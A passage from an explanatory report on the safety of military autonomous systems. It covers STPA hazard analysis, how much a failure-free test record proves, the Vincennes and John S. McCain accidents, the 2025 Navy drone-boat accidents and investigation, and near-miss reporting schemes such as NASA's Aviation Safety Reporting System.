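System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a loss of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as civilian deaths, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. For every command, they ask how giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could be dangerous. Applied to the operator's order to abort an attack, the questions might produce these answers:

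- He does not give the order, because he thinks only the commander may.
- He gives it when the target is a real launcher, and rockets hit the patrol.
- He gives it too late, because the video reaches him after a delay.
- The order lapses too soon, because the drone resumes its attack after a lost link returns.

Finally, the analysts work out why each of these could happen and write a requirement to prevent it. For the lapsed order, they might require the drone to treat an abort as final until the operator issues a new attack order. That accident can happen without any component failing, since the drone could be working exactly as programmed. STPA also covers timing directly, unlike the paired-loop method for tracing bad information.

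Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* reports that an STPA review of the American ballistic missile defence system found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that officials delayed deployment and testing for six months. Leveson invented STPA, so this is not an independent account, but the length of the delay suggests that officials took the findings seriously.

STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot fill in the risk matrix and is better at finding hazards than at ranking them. A programme can use it to list hazards, then rate them and assign them to an official under MIL-STD-882. The method also depends on analysts drawing the right diagram. If they leave out the old target database, for example, they will not ask what happens when it is wrong.

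### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a team completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need 29,956 trials without a failure, which takes about 300 days at 100 trials a day. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. To show that a catastrophic hazard is "improbable", meaning its probability is less than one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

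Even a system that is better than required will often fail such a test. One that fails on average once in 20,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 284,000 trials.

Military tests are often far smaller. Johnson presents results from a student thesis in which programs predicted whether a ship with a laser weapon would survive a simulated drone swarm. When the ship shot at armed drones first, the best program was right in 33 of 34 cases. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. The ship won 89% of its simulated battles with this tactic, so a program that always predicted victory would have scored almost as well.

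Trials also have to be independent. If testers take 100 images on each of 300 flights, they have 30,000 images but only 300 sets of weather, roads and vehicles. The result applies only to conditions like those tested. If a system completes 29,700 trials in desert and 300 in towns without a failure, the trials show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for this mixture, but only that it is below about 1 in 100 in towns.

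The Navy's early tests of Aegis, the combat system on USS Vincennes, show how a test can overstate a crew's ability. Threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range shortly before each one. Congressional auditors reported in 1988 that crews could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of an attack. Even many repetitions of such a test would provide little evidence of how a crew would perform when surprised by an unidentified aircraft.

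### What makes test results out of date

A software update can invalidate earlier trials. Changing a map's colour probably leaves most of the evidence valid, but retraining a neural network may change its output for any image. A force that retrains its targeting software every month would need to run about 1,000 trials a day to repeat the 30,000-trial test each time. Computers can run that many simulations, but they cannot produce 30,000 decisions by real crews.

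Refusing to update is also dangerous, as Dhahran showed. One compromise is to test the new version on every past failure and near miss, use the new version first where an error would do little harm, and keep the old version ready to restore. A separate runtime monitor also helps, since it stays valid after the update.

Adaptive enemies are a harder problem because they do not choose situations at random. Suppose the drone mislabels one vehicle in 10,000, always because a certain pattern of shadow falls across the load. An enemy who discovers this can paint the pattern on every launcher. In combat, the drone may then mislabel almost every launcher, even though the rate measured in testing was accurate. Testers can pay people to search for such weaknesses, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing.

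Test results also depend on the crew. A 40-minute demonstration changed how simulated drone crews shared information, so a result from a well-trained crew may not hold for its replacements. Some of the sailors on watch before the destroyer USS John S. McCain's 2017 collision were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system.

### USS Vincennes and USS John S. McCain

Ding traces such accidents to procurement. The American military has usually developed software using a "waterfall" model, in which a contractor settles the requirements and then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Users try the system only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. He argues that this produces confusing screens, hides how crews will really use the system, and leaves known faults in place.

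When USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, the airliner was climbing and Aegis had displayed its altitude correctly, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

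Another possible explanation, also involving the design, is that Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told, correctly, that the American aircraft was descending. The system did not alert the crew to the change.

The Navy's investigators gave more weight to the crew's role. They concluded that people under stress had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. One officer who directed the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes. The captain of USS Sides, a simpler frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft no threat. The mistake was therefore avoidable, though Sides was not exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats at the time.

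In August 2017, USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the steering system into backup mode, which let several stations take control. He later told a second sailor to take over the throttles. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought he had lost steering. When they tried to slow down, the touch screen no longer linked the two propellers' throttles, so only the left propeller slowed and the ship swung further left.

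Defense Daily's *Navy Releases First Report On DDG Collisions, Finds Crew Failures* reports that the Navy at first attributed the accident to many mistakes by the crew and its leaders. The sailors were exhausted and had too little training on the system. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the civilian agency that investigates American transport accidents, concluded that the touch-screen design had made their errors more likely. Crews had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder accidentally. The captain preferred backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system.

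The evidence that design was a cause is stronger for the McCain collision than for the Vincennes shootdown, where nobody knows whether a better display would have changed the crew's minds. Even so, design only partly explains the McCain collision. Tired, poorly trained crews can evidently have collisions with ordinary controls. Two months earlier, USS Fitzgerald had collided with a container ship, killing seven of its sailors, and touch-screen steering had no reported role.

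It is still unwise to end an investigation at operator error. The Navy dismissed the McCain's top officers, but any replacement would have had the same controls. The physical throttles it later decided to add protect every crew that uses the redesigned system. Operators overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls when the Navy surveyed its ships, and the Navy could have learned this years earlier by asking them.

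Ding agrees that human error played a part. His study shows how procurement can contribute to accidents, but not how often, because he did not compare all waterfall projects with all others. His one successful case is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Its Air Force developers worked closely with users and corrected a failure within 12 hours. That is encouraging, but the airlift lasted only 17 days, and rather than killing the wrong people, a planning error would have left an aircraft without a tanker.

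The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring* reports that the Navy fixed requirements for large uncrewed ships and submarines before it had developed the technology. GAO, the congressional audit office, linked this to delays and limited capabilities, but not to accidents, and recommended iterative development instead.

### The Navy's drone boat accidents

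On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out of a harbour in southern California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the only official finding that the Navy appears to have made public. A spokesperson said a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

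A few weeks later, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled during a separate test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea Technologies boat hit it at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and quoted a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accidental one between two drone vessels.

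No final report on either accident had come to light by early December 2026. The public AI Incident Database bases its entry on the capsizing on a single press article. Meanwhile, the boats are being used for more dangerous work. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that American forces used three of Saronic's Corsairs to strike an Iranian naval base in July 2026, and that BlackSea's boat took part in its first live-fire exercise the same month. The Navy may have found and corrected the faults privately, but outsiders cannot check.

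### From making safe to retraining

The first job after an event is to rescue people and make the machine safe. An autonomous system can still be dangerous when it is stationary, since a drone boat with a silent engine may act on the next command it receives. The crew should lock any weapons and physically disconnect the propulsion, or cut the control link if the machine has a safe response to losing it.

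Commanders should then suspend the same software wherever it runs, including in other vehicles. After the capsizing, everyone in that training activity stopped work for a safety review, but the collision came weeks later in a different test. If the two accidents shared a fault, a wider suspension might have prevented the second, although Reuters's source did not say they did. After the collision, the Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. In wartime, a full suspension could leave a ship undefended, so a commander might disable only the suspect function or require a person to approve its use.

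Investigators need the logs before anyone restarts or updates the machine. They need the exact software version, the sensor data, the messages, the operator's screen and the source of every command. If the source of each command was logged, investigators could tell whether a person or a program had started the drone boat's engine. They can then replay the event, though software that makes random choices or keeps learning may behave differently unless they also saved its state.

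Investigators should trace the causes back through the design, the contract and the test programme instead of stopping at the last person to touch the controls. They should then use the standard's order of remedies to choose a correction. After the capsizing, the Navy announced "additional safety procedures", the weakest type of remedy on the list. A switch that disconnects the engine whenever a boat is under tow would be stronger.

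If investigators find a new hazard, or find that a known one is worse than engineers thought, the responsible official must formally accept the revised risk. Crews should retrain on the corrected system before they return to duty, because habits they formed to work around the old fault may be dangerous with the new design.

### Secrecy, blame and near misses

The military can publish a great deal about an accident when it chooses to, although secrecy sometimes protects lives because an enemy could exploit a published fault. After an F/A-18 went overboard from the carrier Harry S. Truman in May 2025, the U.S. Navy disclosed which part of the arresting gear had failed and cited poor maintenance, too few staff and insufficient training. It has released nothing comparable about the drone boats.

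A civilian accident shows how much more investigators can share. In August 2024, a small drone boat belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collided with a motor yacht on Lake Erie, causing one minor injury. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports the NTSB's findings that only about a foot of the drone's hull showed above the water and that the yacht was unlikely to detect it by radar. The drone was holding its position automatically while its pilot passively monitored it from shore, which the NTSB judged insufficient in waters full of pleasure boats. The NTSB told NOAA to match the level of monitoring to the boat's actual autonomy, location and mode. It also found that no industry-wide standards covered collision avoidance for such vessels in US waters. Other operators can use all of these findings,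 although they became available more than two years after the collision.

Blame discourages people from reporting what they know. In November 2013, a target drone with a malfunctioning control system hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville, injured two sailors and caused $30 million in damage. The Navy's report recommended action against the captain and three of his crew for not doing enough to stop the drone, according to Claims Journal (2014), and the public learned of it after a newspaper filed a records request. Some punishment may be justified, but sailors who expect it have a reason not to report close calls.

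Blame can also distort an inquiry. Ding argues that military boards tend to avoid examining how a system was designed, because the officers who staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The armed forces also run separate safety investigations, in which commanders cannot use protected witness statements to discipline anyone. The protection encourages witnesses to be honest but keeps much of the most useful evidence out of public reports.

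Near misses get the least scrutiny because the military grades accidents by the damage done. UA.News' *US Navy records most Class A incidents in a decade* gives the Navy's threshold for the most serious class as $2.5 million in damage, a destroyed aircraft, a death or a permanent total disability. The Navy counted 16 such aviation accidents and 11 involving ships in fiscal year 2026. A capsized support boat whose captain swims away would normally fall below that threshold, even though he could have drowned. MIL-STD-882 requires programme offices to supply hazard analyses only for investigations of the two most serious classes. Investigators who waited for a catastrophe would never study the 72% of dangerous errors that the team in the earlier example stopped.

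Civil aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to share warnings about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

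The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and warns the industry. The aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Analysts can use the reports to find shared problems, such as crews at different airlines misreading the same chart, but they cannot measure how often an error occurs because people choose what to report.

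A military version could remove the names of people and units, keep sensitive details on classified networks and still warn every crew that uses the same software. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a similar draft that Congress has considered. Under it, military and contractor staff could report incidents in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably cause it or operates outside its approved limits. That would cover a near miss such as the false report on the Chinese ship. Whether the analyst who wrote that report would disclose the error depends on which office receives incident reports and whether it can punish him.
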